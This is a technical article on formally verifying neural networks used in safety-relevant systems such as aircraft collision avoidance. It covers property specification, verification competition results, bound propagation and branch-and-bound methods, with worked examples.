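# Deep learning architectures in safety-relevant systems and how they affect verification

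## Neural networks, safety properties and what verification means

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that a computer fits to data. Programmers choose its general form, and a training procedure then sets the numbers inside it, of which there may be thousands or many millions. Engineers use neural networks in safety-relevant systems, where a malfunction or a failure to act can contribute to physical harm. Examples include driver assistance, medical diagnosis and aircraft collision avoidance. The strictest way to judge whether a network behaves acceptably is verification, which means proving a precise statement about the network for every input in a given set, or finding an input for which the statement is false. How far this succeeds depends partly on the network's architecture, which consists of the operations it performs and the connections between them, but not the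 numbers set by training.

### Neurons, layers and weights

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. Three activation functions are very common. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns max(0, x), so it keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps it to a value between −1 and 1. Without activation functions, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. An analyst can split the ReLU exactly into two linear cases because it consists of two straight pieces, but the sigmoid and tanh are curved and cannot be split this way.

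A layer is a group of neurons that read the same inputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer number i as

$$z_i = \sigma_i(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $z_{i-1}$ holds the values from the layer before, $W_i$ the weights, $b_i$ the biases and $\sigma_i$ the activation function. The whole network applies its layers one after another.

A network can be small enough to fit on one line. The running example of Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, a paper that introduced a verification algorithm of that name, has one input, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases:

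$$f(x) = 1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(1\cdot x) + (-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-1\cdot x)$$

For x = 3 the hidden neurons give 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −2 they give 0 and 2, and the output is −2. The network returns its input for every x. If the last weight changes from −1 to 1, the same architecture computes the absolute value of x.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on a set of examples. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly takes a few examples and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on them. Training does not directly constrain the network's behaviour on inputs outside the training set, so that behaviour has to be checked separately.

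### Why reading the code tells an assessor little

Before a safety-relevant product goes into service, its manufacturer must demonstrate to a certification authority that it meets a set of high-level requirements (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*). In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) ask for evidence thorough enough to support an assurance case, a structured argument for why people can trust the system in its intended use.

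Much of the evidence used to verify ordinary software comes from reading the program. A neural network's program is too short to provide much evidence. Liu and colleagues define the complete structure of a network in about ten lines of code. A layer is a weight matrix, a bias vector and an activation function, and a network is a list of layers. The same lines could define a collision-avoidance controller or a program that recognises handwritten digits, because the network's behaviour is determined by its weights.

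Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the road-vehicle safety standard, likewise argue that because training "implements" the function, the layers amount to a generic execution layer. They add two complications. Retraining on slightly different data can arbitrarily rearrange a network's internals, so an assessor who has worked out what a group of neurons does may have to start again after the next update. The training set also takes the place of a specification, but a finite list of examples is necessarily incomplete, which is one reason neural networks are hard to reconcile with software standards.

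### Properties, proofs and counterexamples

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network runs. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruding aircraft, the direction in which it lies, its relative heading, and the two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and five outputs, one score for each possible piece of advice. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

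Suppose the requirement is that a closing aircraft must trigger a turn advisory. Nobody can check that sentence against a network until "closing" has numbers. A property, in the form that Liu and colleagues give it, is a claim about two sets:

$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in Y$$

The property holds if, for every input in X, the output lies in Y. In the version that Katz and colleagues checked, X contains the situations in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about three and a half degrees) of straight ahead. In these situations, the intruder is also flying in almost exactly the opposite direction to the aircraft at 960 feet per second or more, and the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second. Y contains the outputs in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y.

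Testing means running the network on selected inputs from X and checking the results. It can find a counterexample, and it takes little enough computing to work on very large networks, but however many tests pass, the inputs between the tested points remain unexamined. Some authors, including Ashmore and colleagues, count testing as a kind of verification. Huang and colleagues reserve the word for techniques that provide a guarantee. The narrower usage is better for an assessor, who needs to know whether a network was tested or a guarantee was obtained. Katz and colleagues, for example, proved the closing-aircraft property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours of computing.

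The same scheme also covers local robustness, where X is every input within a given distance of one chosen input and Y is every output that leads to the same decision. Katz and colleagues picked five points in an ACAS Xu network. At one of them, their tool found an input within a distance of 0.05 for which the network gives different advice, and proved that no such input exists within 0.025.

A verification method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. The absolute-value network from above shows how a method can be sound but incomplete. For all inputs between −1 and 1, the network's output never exceeds 1. A simple method might try to prove this by bounding each hidden neuron separately. Each neuron can reach 1, so the method calculates an upper bound of 2 for their sum and returns "unknown". It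 does not account for the fact that the two neurons are never positive together. Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes this. On either side, one neuron is always zero, so the sum cannot exceed 1, and the two cases together prove the property. However, n ReLU neurons can produce up to 2<sup>n</sup> cases, and verification is computationally hard in the worst case. Reluplex is complete, but it ran out of time on one of the ten ACAS Xu properties and on four of the 45 networks for another.

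A false proof misleads the assessor, whereas an "unknown" result from a verifier leaves the assessor no worse off than before. The field's annual tool competition reflects this difference in its scoring. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer.

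A proof that an algorithm is sound does not guarantee that its implementation is. Katz and colleagues proved their algorithm sound, but they state that this guarantee does not cover their implementation, which uses rounded floating-point arithmetic for speed. Rounding also affects what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions of the competition accepted inputs that broke a property only within a numerical tolerance, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could in principle both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and only a violation that reappears without any tolerance in a reference run can overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the reference run also uses rounded arithmetic. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when an optimised search through sample points finds no violation.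 Its developer openly labels these results unsound, but an assessor who sees only the verdict would not notice that it isn't backed by a proof.

### A proved property and a safe aircraft

Whether the network satisfies the property is one question. Whether the property captures safety is another, and no verification tool can answer it.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the closing-aircraft property leaves out. At the speeds it specifies, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by three degrees per second, which moves the aircraft about 20 feet to the side in that time. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet with no vertical separation. For two aircraft at the same altitude, the turn advisory that the proof guarantees therefore comes far too late to help. Advice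 given much earlier would help, but the property places no condition on it.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) addresses the second question. Such properties concern a single run of the network, whereas a collision results from a sequence of advisories and the aircraft's movement between them. Bak and Tran therefore analysed the networks and the flight dynamics together. Their method divides all possible near-collisions into small regions and works backwards, one second at a time, to find which earlier situations could have led there. To keep the number of cases finite, it rounds the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before running the network. When this produced a path from a safe starting distance to a near-collision, Bak and Tran replayed it on the original system without the rounding.

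The analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. The search still found real failures, usually in less than a minute. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. Random simulation would have been a poor way to find such cases. In encounters where the vertical separation shrinks over time, batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged 0.07 failures, so most batches contained none.

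A network can also violate a property without making the system unsafe. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" was never the worst-scoring advice for a distant and much slower intruder, and found violations in 35 of 36 networks. These were acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. Another counterexample exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original lookup table, and the planned remedy was retraining. The tool reports both results in the same way, so only someone who knows the system can tell which one needs fixing.

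*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) usefully distinguishes dependability, which is a property of a component, from safety, which is a property of the whole system. Verifying a network yields evidence about one component of a system.

### Four senses of "flexible"

Salay and colleagues remark that more expressive machine-learning models are typically less transparent. A common claim is that more flexible architectures also make networks less verifiable. A network is verifiable to the extent that the available methods and computing time suffice to prove or refute a stated property. The claim is hard to assess because "flexible" can mean at least four things.

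The range of functions that a model can represent depends mostly on its number of neurons and layers. It varies very little between families of model, since even a plain network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough.

The variety of operations in an architecture also affects verification, because a verifier needs a way to bound each one. Some architectures use only weighted sums and simple activation functions, while others multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, or divide exponentials by their sum.

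Architectures also differ in whether they have memory or accept inputs of variable length. For those that do, the property has to specify how many steps it covers and what the memory contains at the start. The ACAS Xu networks have no memory, but the system around them stores the last advisory and uses it to select a network.

Finally, the output may depend on random sampling, so the same input can produce different outputs. A claim about every input must then either cover every random draw or be a claim about probabilities.

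Most models an assessor is likely to meet belong to one of six families. The range of functions matters for all six, and the table shows how they differ in the other three respects.

| Family | How it works | Operations beyond weighted sums and simple activations | Memory or variable-length input | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | Values pass once through the layers, from input to output; convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, reuse the same weights across the picture. | Few | No | No |
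| LSTM (long short-term memory) | The network reads a sequence step by step and carries an internal state along, parts of which it keeps or overwrites. | Products of computed values | Yes | No |
| Autoencoder | One half compresses the input into a short code and the other half reconstructs the input from it. | Few in the basic form | Not in the basic form | Only in variational versions |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | Layers of random on-off units, with connections that work in both directions, define a probability distribution over data. | Repeated updates in place of a single pass | No | Yes |
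| GAN (generative adversarial network) | A generator turns random noise into artificial data, and training pits it against a discriminator that tries to tell those data from real ones. | Depends on the two networks inside | Not in the basic form | Yes, through the noise |
| Transformer | Each element of a sequence draws on the others, with weightings that the network computes afresh for every input. | Products of computed values, normalised exponentials | Variable length | Only when it generates output by sampling |

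Verification research has covered these families unevenly. Ladner and colleagues' overview of competition benchmarks lists fully connected and convolutional networks, transformers for images, and one GAN, whose noise the benchmark treats as additional input. It contains no LSTM, autoencoder or Boltzmann machine, although several of the competing tools support recurrent networks, which include LSTMs. The networks in the image transformer benchmark have about 70,000 parameters, while the largest convolutional network has 138 million. The people who propose benchmarks choose these sizes, so the gap may reflect what they expect the tools to handle as much as any limit of the architecture.

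## Identifying the architecture and stating the property

To plan an analysis, an assessor needs to know more than a network's family, such as "convolutional network". Two convolutional networks may differ a thousandfold in size, and one of them may contain an operation that no available tool can bound. The assessor therefore identifies the specific network and its function in the system before stating the property.

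### Reading the exported network

Most programming frameworks for neural networks can export a network to ONNX, the file format that the verification competition uses. An ONNX file stores the network as a computation graph. Each node is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, the edges record where its result goes next, and the weights are in the same file. The assessor uses it to list:

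1. the operations, including any that occur only once
2. the number of parameters (weights and biases)
3. the input dimension, meaning how many numbers go in
4. any internal state that the network carries over from one run to the next
5. any random sampling

State and sampling are easy to miss because they may appear in the graph only as an additional input. The surrounding software then supplies the previous state, or fresh random numbers, at each run, so the assessor has to check where every input comes from.

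An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 neurons in each hidden layer. It uses only weighted sums and ReLUs, with no state or sampling. It has 13,305 parameters (300 in the first hidden layer, 12,750 in the remaining hidden layers, and 255 in the output layer).

The operations come first on the list because a tool cannot start verifying a network unless it supports every operation in it. Bright, a verifier that entered the 2026 competition, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that all seven tools solved ACAS Xu problems, but only α,β-CROWN solved any problem in a set of traffic-sign classifiers that use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1. α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026.

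Counting the inputs in the file is safer than copying the number from documentation. For example, the competition's own overview lists between 1 and 308 inputs for an object detector whose images contain 3 × 52 × 52 = 8,112 values.

The exported network may also differ from the one in the product. The people who proposed that object detector had replaced most of the original with a much smaller network to make verification easier. Another team started from a database index in which one network chooses which other network runs next. Verification tools could not handle the choice, so the team trained a single larger network to replace them all. A proof about a replacement network does not carry over to the original, because the two have different weights and may give different outputs.

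Developers sometimes also add operations for the analysis. A benchmark for electric power grids contains a network that predicts how to run the grid, followed by a block of sines, cosines and squares that calculates how far the prediction violates physical limits. The block is there because the property language could not express those formulas. Counting its operations as part of the deployed network would overstate that network's complexity. For every such change, the developer should either show that the outputs stay the same or accept that the result applies to a different network.

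Finally, the assessor should record the software version and the processor. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. They scored the competition twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. On one set of image classifiers, a tool called NNV had 190 proofs accepted under exact scoring, but 19 of them counted as wrong under the tolerance. For 2026, the organisers specified a single version of the program that runs the networks during counterexample checks.

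### What the network does in the system

The same architecture can do very different jobs, and the job determines what a useful property looks like.

Some networks output commands or advice, as in ACAS Xu. Their inputs are often physical quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can write both the input and output sides of the property in familiar units. They can also link the verification result to the vehicle's motion. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses verification tools to bound a network's advice, then combines those bounds with limits on how the aircraft can move. It proves entire encounters safe for systems inspired by ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu.

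A perception network turns raw sensor data, such as a camera image, into a description of the surroundings. The required output is usually clear ("there is a pedestrian"), but it is unclear which inputs should produce it. A prediction network estimates a quantity that nobody can measure yet, such as when a part will fail. Engineers often know which way the estimate should move when a measurement changes, and can state this as a property.

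Other networks monitor another component and raise an alarm. One competition benchmark contains two small classifiers of this type, one that recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and one that recognises medical questions, so that a larger system can handle these messages carefully. A property for a monitor normally requires an alarm for every input in a dangerous set. A monitor that always raises the alarm would satisfy this property, so the assessor also needs one that specifies when the monitor must not raise an alarm.

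A network that only produces training or test data has no output in the running system. Its mistakes can still cause harm through the network that learns from the data, but a proof about the first network would not show whether they did. The assessor should therefore examine the data and the network trained on them.

A network's job depends on how it is used and cannot be determined from its file. Airlines could use the network in the worked example below to schedule maintenance on the ground or to inform pilots about the state of a component during flight. The computation would be the same, but there would be much less time to correct an error during flight.

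### Which facts predict difficulty

Developers quote parameter count more often than any other figure, but it is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The table compares four benchmarks from the 2025 competition. The lattice networks are ReLU networks that select among a fixed set of linear functions, and VGGNet16 is a large convolutional image classifier. The last column gives the best tool's result, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

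| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Tools that solved any problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 7 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 7 | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 4 | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 3 | 125 of 200 |

The transformers have about one two-thousandth of VGGNet16's parameters, yet they are the only networks in the table with unsolved problems.

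The number of inputs explains part of the pattern. A verifier can cut the range of each input into pieces and check every combination separately. With ten pieces per input, a lattice network with two inputs needs 100 checks, and an ACAS Xu network with five needs 100,000. A network that takes an image with 3,072 values would need 10<sup>3072</sup> checks, so the verifier has to split the problem another way, usually by neuron.

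For verification, the relevant input count is the number of inputs the property allows to vary. VGGNet16 has the most inputs of any network here, at 150,528, but its properties range from changes to a single pixel up to changes to every input value. When only one pixel can change, the verifier has very few free inputs, whatever the size of the image.

These benchmarks were not designed for comparison with each other, and several details favour the larger networks. The lattice networks' parameter counts include many weights that are zero. In the 2026 edition, the time limit averaged 20 minutes for each VGGNet16 problem and was 100 seconds for each transformer problem. The people who proposed the transformer benchmark also removed every image that a simple method could prove or an attack could break, so the 200 problems are the hard ones that remained.

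The CIFAR-100 benchmark in the same competition allows a fairer comparison. Its convolutional networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, but they have the same number of inputs as the transformers (3,072) and the same time limit (100 seconds), and its proposers also removed the images that were easy to prove. α,β-CROWN left 71 of those 200 problems unsolved, compared with 75 for the transformers. The transformers were therefore about as hard to verify as convolutional networks some forty times their size. Differences in training may explain some of this, but the result suggests that a transformer's operations make it much harder to verify per parameter.

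Two networks can compute the same function and yet one can be harder to verify than the other. Verification researchers call a neuron stable if the sum that enters its ReLU stays positive, or stays negative, for every input in the set. A stable neuron behaves as a straight line and needs no case split. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the outputs remain the same. Ladner and colleagues include the rewritten networks as a benchmark because they are harder to verify. The range of functions that an architecture can represent therefore cannot explain the added difficulty.

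Network size matters in some cases. Ladner and colleagues also report a test of six image classifiers, in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 robustness properties per network. Each pair of classifiers included one with a standard convolutional design and one with wider layers.

| Images and permitted change per pixel value | Unsolved, standard width | Unsolved, wider layers |
|---|---|---|
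| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

Widening the layers doubled the failures in one setting and made no difference in another. The networks in the 8/255 row had also been trained to withstand larger changes, which may be why so few of their properties remained undecided.

No single number predicts how hard a property will be to verify, so a quick trial is often the best forecast. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the 2026 competition, first searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation, which computes limits on the neurons' values layer by layer, without ever splitting the problem into cases. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. An assessor could run a tool of this kind on a sample of properties before committing to weeks of computing.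 The results should serve only as a forecast, because the organisers also counted 14 of SuperSimple's answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

### A worked example: the remaining life of an aircraft component

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, contributed three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a component such as a bearing or a pump. The input is a window of sensor readings from successive moments, and the output is one number. According to the inventory, the networks have convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs, 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. They process a sequence but have no internal state, because each run receives the whole window at once.

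Kaulen and colleagues describe three types of property in words. In the formulas below, x⁰ is a window recorded in the test data, x is any other window, and f(x) is the estimated life.

The robustness property requires that small errors in a few readings do not change the estimate much. If S is the set of readings that may be wrong, it becomes

$$|x_i - x^0_i| \le \delta\,|x^0_i| \;\text{ for } i \in S, \quad x_i = x^0_i \;\text{ for } i \notin S \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; |f(x) - f(x^0)| \le \varepsilon$$

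The benchmark uses values of δ from 5% to 40% and includes 2 to 16 readings in S. The verbal statement of the property doesn't specify what the percentage refers to, but the formula does. It is a share of the recorded reading, so a reading of zero cannot vary at all. If it were a share of the sensor's full range, a reading of zero could vary like any other. The assessor also has to choose ε, and might treat the two directions of error differently, since an estimate that is too long is more dangerous than one that is too short.

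The monotonicity property requires that signs of wear never lengthen the estimate. Suppose that higher readings in S indicate more wear. Then

$$x^0_i \le x_i \le x^0_i + \sigma\,|x^0_i| \;\text{ for } i \in S, \quad x_i = x^0_i \;\text{ for } i \notin S \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f(x) \le f(x^0)$$

with σ between 5% and 20%. This is weaker than it looks. Imagine a network that estimates 100 hours at the recorded window, 60 hours when the readings rise by 10%, and 90 hours when they rise by 20%. It satisfies the formula, because 60 and 90 are both below 100, although the estimate goes up between 10% and 20% as the wear gets worse. To exclude this, the property must compare any two windows:

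$$x_i \le x'_i \;\text{ for } i \in S, \quad x_i = x'_i \;\text{ for } i \notin S \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f(x') \le f(x)$$

The if-then property does not depend on a recorded window. It requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges:

$$l_i \le x_i \le u_i \;\text{ for every } i \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; a \le f(x) \le b$$

This covers more inputs than the local properties, but the ranges limit each reading separately. They therefore allow windows in which a temperature jumps up and down at every step, which no real component's temperature would do. A counterexample may be such a window, so an engineer has to decide whether it could occur.

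Six of the seven tools solved all 62 problems, with 39 proofs and 23 counterexamples. The counterexamples do not show that more than a third of the network's behaviour is faulty, because the property may rule out correct behaviour. If a reading really changes by 40%, the component may well have deteriorated, and a large change in the estimate could be correct.

To run a tool, the assessor translates the formula into VNN-LIB, the standard property language. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to the requirement. For robustness, it contains the limits on x and the condition that f(x) differs from f(x⁰) by more than ε. The result "unsat" means that no such input exists, so the property holds. If a unit error puts a lower limit above the upper one, no input satisfies the file, and the tool correctly reports "unsat" without having examined the network's behaviour. This mistake is especially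 dangerous because the result looks like proof that the property holds. The assessor can catch it by checking that at least one recorded window satisfies the input limits.

Until 2026, the VNN-LIB language also limited which properties an assessor could state. Version 1.0 could not describe two runs of the same network, so it could not express a comparison of two windows. It also had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) formally defines the grammar and meaning, and adds support for properties over several networks, several runs and hidden layers. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu that exist only in the new version.

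### When nobody can write down the input set

All of these formulas depend on inputs with a physical meaning. A network that processes camera images should report a pedestrian in every image that contains one. Stating this requirement as a formal property would mean defining "all images containing a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. This is difficult because pedestrians differ in clothing, posture, distance and lighting, and may be partly hidden by cars. A formula that separated these images from all others would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector and would make the network unnecessary.

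Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, called this a lack of requirements specification and proposed to specify the test data instead. In their example, 40% of the test images come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. Each condition has its own required accuracy, such as recognising 90% of pedestrians on fine days and 85% on fine nights. Engineers can check such a requirement by testing, but it allows the network to miss one pedestrian in ten on fine days and does not specify which. For a proof, the assessor needs a definable set of inputs, and researchers have used several substitutes.

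The most common input set contains a chosen image and versions of it with small pixel changes. In the vision transformer benchmark, each of the 3,072 values may change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, and the classification must stay the same. This set is easy to define, but it contains only near-copies of one picture. If a pedestrian takes a step to the left, many pixels change by much more than 1/255. A network can also be locally robust around an image it misclassifies, and the two transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly.

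The required output can also be too weak. The property for the object detector above holds if at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. A detector could satisfy this property and still report several objects that do not exist, which might make a car brake for no reason.

Another substitute describes how the camera moves. The MetaRoom benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate what a camera would see after a small movement. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems, 94 of them with proofs. The movements are tiny, for example a rotation of 0.00025 degrees or a hundredth of a millimetre forwards, which a robot travelling at one metre per second covers in a hundred-thousandth of a second. The method also leaves out changes in lighting and any object that was absent during the scan. In the competition version, each pixel may take any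 value between its lowest and highest during the movement, independently of the other pixels, so the set of images being checked includes some that no camera position would produce.

A property stated over physical state variables can cover a much larger set of inputs. In one benchmark, an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A generator network produces the camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs, and several tools solved all 60 of the benchmark's problems. However, it remains unproved that the generator can produce every image the real camera might take.

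The same requirement can be met without modelling images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, also studied a taxiing aircraft, which they required to stay on the taxiway. They removed the camera and the perception network from the analysis and kept the controller and the aircraft's motion, modelled with a finite number of states. They first checked that the aircraft would be safe if perception were perfect. Then they worked backwards from the states in which it leaves the taxiway to find which sequences of position estimates could lead there. The result is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, meaning that the modelled aircraft stays on the taxiway if and only if the perception network's estimates satisfy it.

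Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that proving the real camera and network satisfy the assumption is infeasible. They propose using the assumption as a requirement for training and testing, and as a runtime monitor, a component that checks the network's estimates during operation. The aircraft uses the network precisely when it does not know its true position, so they derive a version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. Without the true position to compare against, this version has to be stricter, so the monitor will sometimes reject harmless estimates.

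## Feedforward and convolutional networks

Verification works best on feedforward networks, and the tools for other families mostly extend methods developed for feedforward ones. A verifier can follow the whole computation in one pass, without dealing with memory or random numbers. If the activation functions are ReLUs, the network is also piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the output within each region is a weighted sum of the inputs.

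Convolutional networks with ReLU activations are also piecewise linear. A convolutional layer computes the same small weighted sum at every position in an image, so a verifier can treat it as a fully connected layer in which many weights repeat and most are zero. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, is piecewise linear too, because max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q). Many convolutional networks also contain batch normalisation, which after training only rescales values by constants, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, but neither adds cases for the verifier to consider.

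### A network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show how the main methods work:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad -1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1$$

Suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 2. Let a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ be the sums that enter the two neurons. A neuron is active when its sum is positive, in which case it passes the sum on, and inactive when it outputs zero. That gives four cases:

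| First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The property holds, and 2 is the true maximum. But each neuron whose sign can vary doubles the number of possible cases, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons has up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

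Most of these cases may be impossible. If a network has two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between on and off along a straight line in the input plane. A hundred such lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than 2<sup>100</sup>. This is one reason networks with few inputs are easier to verify.

### Bounding the output

Interval bound propagation computes the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron, one layer at a time. In this example, a and b each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The bound of 4 is sound but too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores the fact that the two neurons share their inputs. a can equal 2 only if x₂ is 1, and b can equal 2 only if x₂ is −1, so they can't both equal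 2 at once.

A linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs by bounding each neuron with a formula. If the sum z entering a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

With l = −2 and u = 2, the right-hand side is z/2 + 1. Adding the bounds for both neurons gives

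$$y \le \frac{a}{2} + 1 + \frac{b}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

The bound improves from 4 to 3 because x₂ cancels out. It is still above 2, because the straight line lies above the ReLU everywhere except at its ends.

The lower bound can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1, since ReLU(z) is never below it. Choosing α = 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, while α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. In a deep network no single choice is best for every neuron, so the verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes (the α in its name) step by step to tighten the final bound.

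Loose bounds are a bigger problem in deeper networks because they loosen the bounds of later layers. Suppose a value y computed in one layer never exceeds 2, and the next layer contains the neuron ReLU(y − 2). This neuron is always inactive and needs no case split. But a verifier that has only established y ≤ 3 cannot prove this, so it has to relax this neuron too, which loosens the bounds for the layer after that.

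### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound combines the relaxation with case splits, but splits only where the bounds are too loose. In the example, the relaxation gives a bound of 3, which is too loose, so the verifier splits on the first neuron.

If the first neuron is inactive, y = ReLU(b), and the relaxation gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 \le 2$$

This case is proved without looking at the second neuron's sign. If the first neuron is active, the bound is

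$$y \le (x_1 + x_2) + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 \le 3$$

This is still too high, so the verifier splits this case again on the second neuron. The output is then either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, and neither exceeds 2. The proof needs three cases instead of four. On a large network the reduction can be much greater, because one good bound may settle a case in which hundreds of neurons are still undecided.

Each split also adds a condition on the inputs. In the inactive case, for example, x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, which excludes half of the input square. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a method that includes such conditions in the bound calculation, although this example does not need them.

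A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the square into 400 smaller squares with sides of 0.1 and relaxing each one separately lowers the bound to 2.05. Using even smaller squares brings the bound closer to 2, but it never reaches 2 because the square in the corner at x₁ = x₂ = 1 always contains points on both sides of b = 0. Input splitting can therefore prove y ≤ 2.1 but not y ≤ 2.

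*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) describes a more recent addition to α,β-CROWN, which uses the bounds to remove parts of the input set where the property is already proved. Suppose the property is y ≤ 2.5. The relaxation gave y ≤ x₁ + 2, which proves the property wherever x₁ is at most 0.5. The verifier then only has to examine x₁ between 0.5 and 1. On this smaller set, a and b lie between −0.5 and 2, and the same formula gives y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This proves the property without any case split. The developers write in Kaulen and colleagues that the technique can cut total running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural network controllers.

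Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because every neuron becomes linear once the sign of its input is fixed. A sigmoid stays curved however finely the verifier divides its range, so the bounds get closer to the true values but may never match them. PyRAT's developers, for instance, claim completeness only for ReLU networks. The sign function is discontinuous, so a relaxation has to cover the whole jump. On the traffic-sign classifiers that use it, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of 45 properties and proved none. Since nearly all the properties were false, the result is little evidence of whether the tool could prove a true one.

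### What the hardness proof implies

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody knows of such a method, and most researchers believe none exists.

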